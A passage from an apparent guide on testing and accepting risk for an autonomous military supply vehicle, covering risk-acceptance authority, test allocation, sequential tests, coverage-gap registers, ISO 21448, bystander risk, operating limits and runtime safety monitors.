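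The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The head of acquisition for the military service accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. A user representative must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The responsible official must accept the risk before people are exposed to the hazard, which may mean before the first live test trip.

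Suppose the supply vehicle makes 2,000 trips over its life, and 1 in 100 dangerous failures kills someone. If the vehicle exactly meets its target, it will have about two dangerous failures and a 2% chance of causing a death. That is a high risk, so the head of logistics couldn't accept it alone under these rules. With twenty such vehicles, the chance of at least one death rises to about a third.

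To move the hazard down to "serious", engineers would need a failure rate below 1 per 20,000 trips. Testers would need about 60,000 trips without a failure to show this, sixty times their budget. Anyone who places this hazard in the "remote" row is relying mostly on engineering analysis, and the person who accepts the risk should know that.

#### Software and its degree of control

Engineers can estimate how often a brake pipe will fail, but not how often new software will. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment. Software has "autonomous" control if nothing else can detect its mistakes and intervene in time, and "semi-autonomous" control if an independent mechanism can. It has less control if a person or another device must complete its commands, and less still if it only supplies information an operator uses to make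 decisions.

Control and severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. At index 1, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, they run only safety tests, and index 5 is for software that has no effect on safety.

The supply vehicle's driving software could kill someone, which puts it at index 1 whether its control is autonomous or semi-autonomous. If engineers leave any of the required work unfinished, they have to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Engineers can learn little from a neural network's code about what the network recognises, so they may be unable to do a meaningful code analysis and would then have to record a high risk.

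### Choosing a level of test

The Department of Defense requires a risk-based level of test assessment and a mission-based risk assessment to inform the test scope for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) describes both.

Testers use a risk-based level of test assessment to work out how much independent testing each decision needs and how much they can rely on data from earlier tests. The manual's example factors include the system's complexity, the quality of its requirements, the realism of the test environment, the adequacy of the developers' own tests, and how sensitive the system is to failure or compromise. Most of these factors concern the quality of the existing evidence and preparation, so a moderately dangerous system may need more independent testing if its earlier tests were poor.

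The manual gives factors but no formula for combining them. *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (Gilmore, 2010) gives a more mechanical method. Testers list what could go wrong with each capability in four areas: software development, integration with other systems, training and use, and information security. They rate each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and for its effect on the mission, rating likelihood high when they are unsure. Then they look up the level of testing in a matrix.

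| Likelihood | Minimal effect | Moderate effect | Severe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | II | III | III |
| Possible | I | II | III |
| Negligible | I | I | II |

At level I, the independent testers rely mainly on data from other tests, such as the developers' own. At level II, typical users carry out their tasks in an independent test under realistic conditions. Level III is a full, dedicated operational test, and DOT&E has to approve the plan. Each capability gets the highest level that any of its risks requires, so having many minor risks doesn't lower the level required by a serious one. Gilmore also required level II or III for any change the users couldn't reverse.

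The effect on the mission can differ from the effect on the equipment, because a complete loss of one capability may matter little if another system can take over. For the supply vehicle, an error in the screen that shows delivery times might be possible but have a minimal effect, which gives level I. A failure to detect a person would be severe, so even a negligible likelihood gives level II.

Gilmore wrote the guidelines for information and business systems and doubted that the approach would help elsewhere, because so many risks in other systems involve loss of life. Nearly every part of the supply vehicle's driving software, for example, could contribute to a fatal accident, so the matrix would assign levels II and III almost everywhere and give little help in choosing between tests. The matrix could still show which tests need independent testers.

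The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) cancelled the guidelines but kept the requirement to assess risk. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance page *Defense Business Systems (DBS)* still refers programmes to the cancelled guidelines.

#### Starting from the mission

A mission-based risk assessment starts with what the system has to accomplish and looks for ways it could fail. The Department of Defense asks testers to consider the mission, the terrain and climate, and the enemy, including threats to AI components. They have to consider threats in combination and update the assessment as test results and intelligence arrive. A separate document, the mission profile, gives the expected frequency of each type of mission. It is the military's counterpart to the exposure estimates for the supply vehicle.

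The manual's example process uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or an outpost without fuel. They draw a diagram of what controls what, then look for control actions that could lead to a loss. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* applies STPA to a car that can swerve when a lorry blocks a junction. In this analysis, the manoeuvre can go wrong in four ways: the car doesn't swerve, swerves when there is no hazard, swerves at the wrong moment, or swerves for too short or too long a time.

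Analysts can derive a test from each unsafe action. For the supply vehicle, they might ask what happens if it releases the brakes too soon after a person steps off the track, or if an enemy jams the satellite signal during a snowstorm. They can then rank the scenarios by their effect on the mission. A table of factors wouldn't lead them to test releasing the brakes too soon, because that depends on the vehicle's timing, not the conditions around it.

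### Dividing the 1,000 trips

Testers still have to decide how many trips to run in each part of the envelope. Suppose they divide the supply vehicle's trips into three groups. On 80% of real trips, the vehicle passes no one on foot, and a dangerous failure causes 1 unit of harm on average. Another 15% of trips pass people on foot in daylight, and 5% pass them at dusk or at night. A dangerous failure in either of these groups causes 20 units on average, because it is much more likely to kill someone.

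If the testers divide the trips by exposure, only 50 take place near people in low light. To include severity, they can multiply exposure by harm, which gives weights of 0.8, 3 and 1 that total 4.8. Daylight trips past people then get 3/4.8 of the budget, or 625 trips. The percentages in brackets are the 95% upper limits on the failure rate if no trip in the group fails.

| Group | By exposure | By exposure × harm | By square root of exposure |
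|---|---|---|---|
| No people on foot | 800 (0.4%) | 167 (1.8%) | 594 (0.5%) |
| People on foot, daylight | 150 (2.0%) | 625 (0.5%) | 257 (1.2%) |
| People on foot, low light | 50 (5.8%) | 208 (1.4%) | 149 (2.0%) |

With tests allocated by exposure, the vehicle could fail on up to 5.8% of low-light trips past people and still have a reasonable chance of a clean test. Allocating by exposure multiplied by harm lowers that limit to 1.4%, but provides less evidence about trips with no people on foot, where the limit rises from 0.4% to 1.8%.

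The calculation assumes that the vehicle is equally likely to fail in every group. In that case, allocating trips in proportion to exposure times harm gives the most precise estimate of the average harm per trip. If the failure rates differ, testers should multiply each group's weight, its exposure times harm, by the square root of its expected failure rate. For example, if they expect the vehicle to fail nine times as often near people in low light as in the other groups, they should triple that group's weight. The allocation then becomes 118, 441 and 441 trips.

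The last column uses the square-root rule from *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, which calls the sampling "risk-weighted". But the rule doesn't account for harm, so the low-light trips would get the same share even if a failure there only scratched the paint. Testers could instead take the square root of exposure times harm, which would give about 247, 478 and 276 trips.

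The method also has a stopping rule. Testers continue until they have estimated the success rate in every group to within a chosen margin. A sufficient number of independent trips for one group is:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the margin and *δ* is the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside it. For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, testers would need 738 trips per group, or 2,214 for all three groups. Even then, they couldn't distinguish a vehicle that fails once per 1,000 trips from one that fails 40 times per 1,000. The rule is better suited to the emergencies the paper simulates, where swerving avoided 81% of collisions and braking alone avoided 45%.

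### When the risk estimate is wrong

The main objection to allocating trips by risk is that the estimates behind the allocation are untested. The testers guessed at the harm and assumed equal failure rates. If they underestimate the risk in one group, they will run few trips there, find few failures, and see no reason to revise the estimate.

Suppose the testers had given low-light failures near people a harm of 1 instead of 20. That group would have received only 13 trips. If the vehicle failed on 3% of such trips, the testers would still have a 67% chance of seeing no failures, and that result might seem to confirm their low estimate.

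One reply is to test in stages and revise the risk estimates between them. The testers could run 400 trips, choose the next 400 based on what they learn, and hold back 200 for surprises. Whatever the estimates are, they should also set a minimum for every group and run the 33 trips that cover every triple of conditions. If there are no surprises, they can allocate the reserved trips according to the latest estimates, so they lose little by holding them back.

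Allocating the first 400 trips in proportion to exposure times harm would give 67 trips without people on foot, 250 past people in daylight and 83 past people in low light. Suppose two dangerous failures occur, both in low light. If every group had the same failure rate, the chance of both falling among those 83 trips would be only about 4%. The testers have good reason to doubt that the rates are equal and to move trips into the low-light group. But if engineers then change the vehicle, the testers can't simply add the later results to the earlier ones.

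Simulation can help with the early stages. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* compares a coarse set of 25 simulated runs with a finer set of 1,165. The coarse set showed roughly where a collision became unavoidable but misplaced the critical warning time by up to half a second. The finer set located the boundary much more precisely. Testers could use a coarse search to find such a boundary and then concentrate their runs around it.

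#### Deciding after each trip

Testers can also decide after each trip whether to continue. In a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, they compare how well two failure rates explain the results so far. For the supply vehicle, the rates could be 1 per 1,000 trips for a bad vehicle and 1 per 10,000 for a good one. Testers divide the probability of the results under the bad rate by their probability under the good rate. This ratio starts at 1. A clean trip multiplies it by 0.999/0.9999, which lowers it slightly, and a failure multiplies it by 10.

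To keep the chance of each kind of mistake at about 5%, the testers accept the vehicle when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19. Acceptance takes about 3,270 trips without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,560. Because the rule sets in advance how failures count, continuing after one doesn't give the vehicle an unplanned second chance.

With 1,000 trips, the test can't show that the vehicle is good enough, but it can catch a very bad vehicle, because two failures within that budget are enough for rejection. The chance of rejection is 96% for a vehicle that fails five times as often as the target allows, 26% for a vehicle exactly at the target, and about 0.5% for a good vehicle.

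Sequential tests partly answer the objection. They can correct a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate, but 83 trips will rarely reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000. Trips without failures can't correct the harm estimates either, so testers need accident records or crash tests for those. Testers should also use some of the reserve for randomly chosen trips, because a plan that always follows the latest risk estimate may never return to conditions they wrongly considered safe.

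### When the budget comes first

Managers can also work backwards. They fix the test at 1,000 trips, find that this supports a limit of 3 failures per 1,000, and then report 3 per 1,000 as the "accepted risk". That figure reflects only the number of trips in the test, since nobody decided that the benefit justified the higher risk.

A limited budget is an abuse only if the person who accepts the risk isn't told about the shortfall in time to act on it. The supply vehicle's planners also have a fixed budget, which leaves them 1,995 trips short of the 2,995 clean trips they need. If each trip costs $500, the missing trips would cost about $1 million. A head of logistics who learns this early enough can ask for the money, restrict the vehicle to less dangerous routes, or ask someone with the necessary authority to accept the higher risk.

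The Department of Defense has a safeguard against working backwards. Its test plans must describe the test's limitations, quantify them where possible, propose a remedy for each, and identify the extra resources each remedy would need. For programmes under its oversight, DOT&E must approve the plan, including the projected funding, before operational testing starts. These rules make it harder to hide a shortfall, although planners could still propose a weak remedy just to meet the requirement.

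Reviewers can check for abuse in two ways. They can compare the date of the risk limit with the dates of the budget and the first test results, and ask the reasons for any later change to the limit or the harm estimates. They can also ask which test results would have led the head of logistics to refuse the vehicle. If none would have, the test did not influence the decision, however many trips it included.

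## Deciding which coverage gaps to accept

A gap register lists the known coverage gaps, with the evidence and the decision on each. Without a register, a system can end up working in untested conditions simply because nobody ruled them out.

Suppose the supply vehicle's testers have finished their 1,000 live trips and covered 134 of the 135 pairs of conditions. The missing pair is snow with no satellite signal. It snowed on only a few test days, and the vehicle had at least a weak signal on all of them. The planners expect this pair on 2% of real trips.

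### What to record about each gap

| Entry | Question | Snow with no satellite signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What share of real trips meets these conditions? | 2% |
| Severity | How much harm could a failure do? | The vehicle could leave the track and kill someone |
| Grounds for inference | What do tests in other conditions imply? | Testers tried snow and signal loss separately, never together |
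| Recognition | Can the vehicle detect these conditions? | Signal loss, yes; snow, usually |
| Who bears the harm | Who could get hurt, and do they benefit? | People walking along the track, who may get nothing from the deliveries |

The planners can't get the 2% by multiplying how often it snows by how often the signal is missing, because wet snow on the antenna can block the signal. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) proposes estimating such dependencies from the sensors of production cars, because roadside observation at a few fixed points may not be representative.

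Exposure also grows with the number of vehicles and the time they spend in use, as the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, notes in its guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). One supply vehicle making 2,000 trips in its life will encounter snow without a signal about 40 times, and twenty such vehicles about 800 times. The register should therefore record how many vehicles a decision covers and for how long.

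A coverage gap that affects few trips can matter more than one that affects many if its failures are more severe. In the earlier example, a dangerous failure did 20 units of harm near pedestrians and 1 unit elsewhere. At equal failure rates, a gap that affects 0.1% of trips, all near pedestrians, is as harmful as one that affects 2% of trips, none near pedestrians.

A vehicle can follow a special rule for certain conditions only if it can detect them. Loss of satellite signal is easy to detect because the receiver reports it. Snow is harder to detect, and Dstl warns more generally that it isn't always easy to tell whether an input is close enough to the training data for the algorithm to be safe.

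With these entries filled in, the planners can choose among five responses and combine them if necessary:

- **Test it.** Run enough trips in the gap to limit the failure rate there.
- **Infer across it.** Use results from other conditions to defend a limit on the failure rate.
- **Exclude it.** Keep the vehicle out of those conditions.
- **Guard it.** Add a safeguard, such as a runtime monitor that stops the vehicle.
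- **Accept it.** Record who accepts the remaining risk, and why.

### Snow without a satellite signal

The number of dangerous failures that a gap adds depends on two figures:

failures added per trip = share of trips in the gap × failure rate in the gap

If the engineers know nothing about the failure rate, they have to allow for every such trip failing. The table compares this case with one where they can defend a claim that the failure rate is at most 3%, and one where the planners cut use in these conditions to 0.05% of trips.

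| Case | Share of trips | Highest failure rate in the gap | Failures added per 1,000 trips | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 2% | 100% | up to 20 | 99.3% |
| Defended inference | 2% | 3% | up to 0.6 | 99.3% |
| Restricted use | 0.05% | 100% | up to 0.5 | 99.3% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3% | up to 0.015 | 99.3% |

With no evidence, this gap alone could add 20 failures per 1,000 trips, when the vehicle's target is 1. With either a sound inference or a restriction, it fits within the target. The coverage percentage is the same in all four cases, so it doesn't help in choosing among them.

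One clean trip in the gap would raise pair coverage to 100%, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate there would still be 95%, and the gap could still add 19 failures per 1,000 trips. To support a limit of 3% by testing alone, the testers would need 99 clean trips in snow without a signal, about a tenth of their live budget. They could disconnect the antenna on snowy days instead of waiting for the signal to fail, although this wouldn't reproduce a signal that comes and goes.

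The planners could restrict use by sending a human-driven lorry whenever the forecast is for snow and the route has poor reception. An autonomous lorry would still meet snow and poor reception together on some trips, because forecasts are sometimes wrong and signals sometimes fail on the way. The 0.05% therefore needs evidence too. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 trips without a single such failure. The planners can check this without driving the trips, by applying the rule to old weather and signal records and counting how often it would have failed.

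A safeguard must also work reliably. If a monitor stopped the vehicle safely on 95% of the trips in the gap, the other 5% could still add 1 failure per 1,000 trips, which equals the entire target failure rate.

The register also needs a running total, because two gaps that each use 0.6 of the target look acceptable alone but exceed it together. Failures in tested conditions count towards the same total. If snow without a signal uses 0.6 of the target, only 0.4 is left for everything else, and showing that the vehicle stays within that would take about 7,340 clean trips in the other conditions instead of 2,995. The testers have about 1,000, so the person who signs would be accepting a shortfall in the evidence whatever they decide about this gap.

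With these figures, I expect most planners to restrict use first, because a dispatch rule can take effect immediately, while engineers may need a whole winter to justify the 3%.

 

### Inferring across a gap

Safe trips in snow and safe trips without a satellite signal are little evidence that the vehicle will drive safely in both conditions at once. Suppose it estimates its position from the satellite signal, the turning of its wheels, and marker posts that its laser sensor detects beside the track. In the snow tests, the wheels slipped, but the satellite signal corrected the resulting position error. In the tests without a signal, the vehicle relied on its wheels, which gripped because the track was dry. In snow without a signal, it has neither the signal nor reliable wheel measurements, so it depends on the posts.

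Inferring how a system will behave in untested conditions requires good reason to believe that the test results carry over. Porter and colleagues argue that the less testers understand a system, the closer the untested conditions must be to the tested ones for the inference to be safe. The inference is safer when the mechanism behind the results is known, when conditions on both sides of the gap have been tested, or when a model of the system has already made correct predictions.

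#### A known mechanism

Engineers can rely on a mechanism only if they know which information the system uses. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) describes an analysis of which pixels most influenced the steering of PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. The road surface had almost no influence, and the steering depended mainly on features that mark where the road isn't. An engineer who assumed that PilotNet followed the surface might worry about snow on the road and overlook snow on the verge, which could matter more.

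#### Tested conditions on both sides

If the vehicle works in light snow and in deep snow, testers may infer that it works in moderate snow. Such interpolation is usually safer than extrapolating beyond the conditions they tested, but Tate warns that behaviour between test points may not be smooth. For example, light snow might leave the edge of the gravel visible, and deep snow might hide it so completely that the vehicle relies on the posts. Moderate snow could half-cover the track and create a false edge that appears in neither case.

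In the planners' table, snow is the most severe kind of precipitation and "no signal" is the worst level of satellite navigation. The tested conditions nearest to snow without a signal, such as snow with a weak signal, are therefore all milder. The engineers would be extrapolating rather than interpolating between tested conditions, so they need stronger support from the mechanism and the model.

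Simulation can show where performance changes steeply, which makes it risky to infer results for untested conditions from nearby tests. Tate describes a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that fits a statistical model to simulated results, looks for these steep regions, and assigns extra tests there while keeping some coverage elsewhere.

#### A validated model

Suppose human-driven lorries carrying the vehicle's sensors have made 200 trips in snow. Engineers can delete the satellite data from the recordings and run the vehicle's positioning software on the rest. If the software's estimated position never strays off the track, the 95% upper limit on that kind of failure is about 1.5% of trips. That leaves about 1.5 percentage points of the 3% limit for all other failures, such as not detecting a person through falling snow, and the engineers would need separate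 evidence for those. If they add two 95% limits, the guaranteed confidence in the total is only 90%.

Recordings can't respond to the vehicle's steering, so the engineers could use the positioning software's results to predict how far the vehicle will drift between posts, then check the prediction with a few runs on a closed track in snow. If the prediction is correct, the 3% would be much easier to defend.

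If a software update changes how the vehicle combines its sensor data, the 200 recordings are still useful, but the engineers have to run them again.

### When an adversary looks for gaps

The planners estimated the 2% from ordinary weather and signal failures, but an enemy with a jammer can choose when the signal fails. If it snows on 10% of trips and the enemy jams the signal on every snowy trip, exposure rises from 2% to 10%. Even with a failure rate of 3%, the gap would add 3 failures per 1,000 trips instead of 0.6.

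The restriction would work no better. It keeps the vehicle at the depot when planners expect snow and poor reception, but the enemy could wait until the vehicle has set out in snow with a full signal and then start jamming. The 0.05% could again become 10%. If the vehicle instead stops whenever it loses the signal in snow, the enemy can stop deliveries just by jamming. Dstl describes a similar weakness in systems that always give way, because an adversary can exploit that behaviour to keep them from doing their job.

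A vehicle's exposure to a condition can change even if no one attacks that vehicle. The Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous aircraft designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict, where it can rely on satellite navigation. Commanders later need the aircraft in a conflict where the enemy denies access to satellite navigation. Losing satellite navigation, which hardly ever happened in the old mission, could happen on every flight in the new one.

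If someone could create a gap deliberately, planners should record how easily they could do so and calculate the risk for all the trips an attacker could reach. They may also need to keep the register secret, since it lists the conditions in which the vehicle's behaviour is least certain. Dstl recommends red teams, groups who try to break the system. Porter and colleagues would also compare how quickly adversaries can find new exploits with how quickly the system's owners can counter them. That comparison is a better guide than past exposure, because an adversary who finds a useful gap will keep using it until someone closes it.

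### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has the most developed rules for such decisions. ISO 21448, published by the international standards organisation (ISO, 2022), applies to road vehicles whose safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance isn't good enough. For example, a working camera that can't make out a person in snow is a SOTIF problem, while a camera with a broken wire falls under another standard, ISO 26262.

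ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3 by discovering the scenarios in Area 3 and changing the system to handle those in Area 2. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. A thousand rare scenarios that dent a bumper may matter less than one common scenario that kills someone, so engineers also have to consider severity and probability.

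Snow without a signal doesn't fit neatly into the table, because the planners know about the scenario but not whether it is hazardous. The cautious approach is to treat it as potentially hazardous and evaluate it with the scenarios in Area 2.

Before release, the manufacturer has to work through several steps:

1. Specify the system, identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria for the residual risk.
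2. Look for weaknesses in the system and for conditions that could trigger them, and change the system where necessary.
3. Choose test methods and targets that sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios.
4. Show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios meets the targets.
5. Show with sufficient confidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.
6. Review all the evidence and argue for or against release.

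Before release, the manufacturer also has to define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. It has to reconsider the risk if new hazards appear or conditions change.

An acceptance criterion can be a comparison or a number. In a draft of the standard, ISO (2021) suggested comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers can already control. If the criterion is a number, such as a maximum probability of harm per hour, engineers must also quantify the residual risk (*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, 2023). The supply vehicle has a numerical target, so "it rarely snows" isn't enough to justify accepting the gap.

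Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. Such a system may brake for an obstacle that isn't there and cause a rear-end collision. In the example, this false braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Engineers set this limit by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of these collisions. If the result were one collision per 2 million kilometres (an invented figure), the test fleet would have to drive about 6 million kilometres without false braking to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

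The calculated test distance is feasible for a braking system but impractical for more automated vehicles. Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the driving, but all of them had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace field tests. They also cite a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over need about as much real-world driving as current driver-assistance systems. That much driving would be practical, but the amount doesn't follow from the calculation.

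ISO 21448 does not cover some of the supply vehicle's problems. It excludes cybersecurity threats, for which ISO refers to a separate standard, and it applies only to series-production road vehicles. ISO is preparing a similar standard for earth-moving machinery, which more closely resembles a vehicle that works on mud and gravel. ISO is also preparing a second edition of ISO 21448 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

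### Can anyone accept a gap that nobody has identified?

Strictly, nobody can accept the risk of an unidentified gap, because accepting a risk requires knowing what it is. If nobody has described the conditions, the head of logistics can't say whether the vehicle could detect them, how severe a failure would be, or who would get hurt. A signature under "all other gaps" would look like a decision, but it wouldn't be based on any of the information in the register.

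The opposing argument is that every system in use has unidentified gaps, including a lorry with a human driver, so refusing to accept them would rule out every system. Delay also does harm when the outposts need fuel. On this view, the person who signs doesn't need to know each gap, only that the gaps together add an acceptably small risk. ISO 21448 takes this approach. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the standard's aim as making an encounter with an unknown hazardous scenario sufficiently unlikely, and counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the residual risk.

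Planners can calculate such a limit, but showing that the vehicle meets it takes a lot of testing. By the estimate from the lorry logs, about 0.7% of trips would bring a situation that the logs don't contain. If the vehicle failed every time, these situations would add 7 failures per 1,000 trips. Suppose the planners reserve a tenth of their target for them, or 0.1 failures per 1,000 trips. The vehicle could then fail in at most 1 in 70 new situations. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to see it handle 209 of them without a failure, which would take about 30,000 trips at the estimated rate. They could save time by seeking out unusual situations, but those might not resemble the ones the vehicle would meet by chance.

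A limit on how often failures happen would apply only while conditions stay much the same. An adversary, a new route or a change of mission could make new situations more common. The limit also doesn't cover how bad the failures are. Planners can partly make up for this by capping the harm whatever the cause, for example with a low top speed or a ban on carrying fuel through a village.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Nobody can accept an unidentified gap individually, because it can't be entered in the register. But someone can accept a limit on the total risk from such gaps, provided they record the evidence, the software version, the network and an expiry date. When testers discover one of these gaps, it should get its own entry and a new decision. If the evidence can't support a limit, the risk is unknown, and the case for a smaller deployment is much stronger.

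### People who didn't choose the risk

When the head of logistics accepts the risk, the person harmed may be someone walking along the track. Dstl notes that bystanders need protection partly because they are less likely to benefit from an autonomous system, and that benefiting one group shouldn't disproportionately harm another. This concern is especially strong for coverage gaps, because bystanders have less evidence about the danger than they would in tested conditions and probably don't know about the gap.

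An average failure rate can hide how unevenly a coverage gap spreads risk. A failure rate of 3% in snow without a signal adds only 0.6 failures per 1,000 trips overall, but the rate in those conditions is 30 per 1,000. Someone who walks to work along the track on snowy mornings could face a vehicle thirty times as likely to fail as the target suggests, while someone who walks there only in summer faces none of this extra risk.

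People on the track already face a risk they didn't choose from human-driven lorries, and an autonomous vehicle that is safer than the lorries leaves them better off. This is a good argument for accepting a coverage gap if the vehicle is safer for the people the gap affects. A lower average risk across the year doesn't help someone who walks there in winter. If the lorries have about 1 dangerous event per 1,000 trips in snow, a vehicle that may have 30 hasn't been shown to be safer for that person.

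One could also argue that bystanders benefit indirectly. People who walk along the track may live at the outposts and need the fuel, or they may gain from similar risks that others bear for them elsewhere. The planners would have to check this, since some walkers may have no connection with the outposts.

A third reply is that requiring everyone's consent would let any passer-by veto a new vehicle, however safe. That requirement seems too strict, but this doesn't justify ignoring passers-by. The planners can consult the people who use the track, warn them when the vehicle is running, and compensate anyone it injures. Compensation is the weakest of these measures because it does nothing to prevent the injury.

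The planners would do better to reduce the risk to the people who would bear it. They could set a separate risk limit for people on foot and keep the vehicle off shared sections of track in snow until the engineers have evidence that it meets that limit. The outposts would sometimes wait longer for fuel, but this would shift some of the burden of the missing tests to those who benefit from the deliveries.

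## Operating limits, monitors and staged fielding for accepted gaps

Planners can make an untested condition tolerable with an operating limit, a runtime monitor or a period of supervised use. Each of these can fail, so testers need evidence that it works. For example, a rule that keeps the supply vehicle off shared track in snow works only if a person or system notices the snow in time and acts on it.

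### Writing a limit that people can apply

An operating limit is a rule about the conditions in which a system may run. "Do not operate in heavy snow" is a poor one, because a dispatcher and an engineer may disagree about what counts as heavy. A usable limit names something measurable, sets a threshold, and states who or what checks it and what happens next. For the supply vehicle, planners might write two rules:

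- Before departure, the dispatcher sends a human-driven lorry if the forecast gives at least a 20% chance of snow and the route includes a stretch with poor reception.
- During a trip, if the laser sensor detects falling snow and the satellite receiver reports no signal for 5 seconds, the vehicle slows to 10 km/h and stops at the next lay-by.

The second rule takes effect only when the vehicle is already in the gap. If the next lay-by is 2 km away, the vehicle will spend 12 minutes driving in the conditions it should avoid. Planners could set the rule to trigger earlier, on a weak signal, but that would also stop many trips that would have gone well.

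Sometimes a dangerous condition is hard to measure, so planners have to use a substitute. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 driverless cars because a car could slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. An operator can check the weather and the map before a car reaches the water, but neither shows exactly where the water is. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

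People who work with a system must also recognise when it has left its limits. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, testers should evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it exits its expected performance envelope. For the supply vehicle, testers could give dispatchers fifty old forecasts, including borderline ones, and count how often the dispatchers apply the rule correctly.

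### How limits wear away

Suppose an outpost is nearly out of fuel, and a dispatcher breaks the rule by sending the vehicle out in snow without a signal. If it arrives safely, the next exception is easier to make. After ten safe trips the rule may look needlessly strict, even though a vehicle that fails on 3% of such trips would complete ten safely 74% of the time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights had survived it.

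Even a few exceptions to an operating limit can raise exposure well above the planned level. The planners expected their dispatch rule to cut exposure to the gap from 2% of trips to 0.05% by blocking the other 1.95%. If dispatchers override the rule on a tenth of those blocked trips, exposure rises to about 0.25%, five times the planned figure. In the worst case, that adds about 2.5 dangerous failures per 1,000 trips, compared with a target of 1.

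Planners can slow this erosion by requiring the person who accepted the risk to approve each override, and by setting a number of overrides at which permission to operate lapses. They should also ask why people override the rule. If the forecasts are usually wrong, improving them will probably help more than reminding people to follow the rule.

A limit can also weaken without anyone violating it. After an update, the satellite receiver might report "weak signal" where it used to report "no signal", and the vehicle would stop less often in the same conditions.

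### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

A runtime monitor enforces a limit while the system is running. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to intervene and guide the system to a fail-safe condition. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017, set out such a design for aircraft. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a similar idea, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

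The design lets engineers use complex software that they can't fully verify, by surrounding it with simpler parts that they can. On the supply vehicle, it could work as follows:

1. The driving software proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still stop the vehicle safely after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, a switch hands control to the backup, which brakes.
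4. The driving software regains control only when a stated condition is met, such as approval from a person.

The monitor and the backup consist of short, hand-written rules, so testers can test them with MC/DC and other conventional methods. Engineers don't have to prove that the neural networks always choose well if the backup can recover from any bad choice.

The latest point at which a monitor can safely intervene is hard to set because it changes with road surface, load and slope. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to react, a vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a dry paved road needs 15 metres to stop. On snow, where it might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres. A monitor set for dry roads would therefore intervene too late on snow, and one set for snow would interrupt many safe manoeuvres on dry roads. The Department of Defense's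 guidebook describes determining such a boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge, and warns that the monitor itself adds complexity and needs verification.

A monitor is also limited to what it can measure. It could easily check the vehicle's speed or tilt, but to check the distance from the edge of the track, it needs the vehicle's position, which the vehicle may lose in snow without a satellite signal. If the monitor and the driving software share a camera, snow on the lens could disable both.

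#### Testing the monitor and the stop

If a monitor misses 5% of entries into snow and every missed trip fails, those trips alone could cause as many failures as the target allows. Assuming that they all fail may not be too pessimistic, because the missed trips aren't a random sample of trips into snow. The light snow that the sensor overlooks might also be the kind that half-covers the track and confuses the driving software.

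The calculation also assumes that stopping is always safe. A vehicle that stops on a bend in falling snow may cause a collision with the lorry behind it. The total is:

failures added = missed entries × failure rate when missed + detected entries × share of stops that go wrong

The table assumes 20 entries per 1,000 trips and a failure on every missed one.

| Entries detected | Stops that go wrong | Failures added per 1,000 trips |
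|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 99% | none | 0.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 5% | 1.2 |

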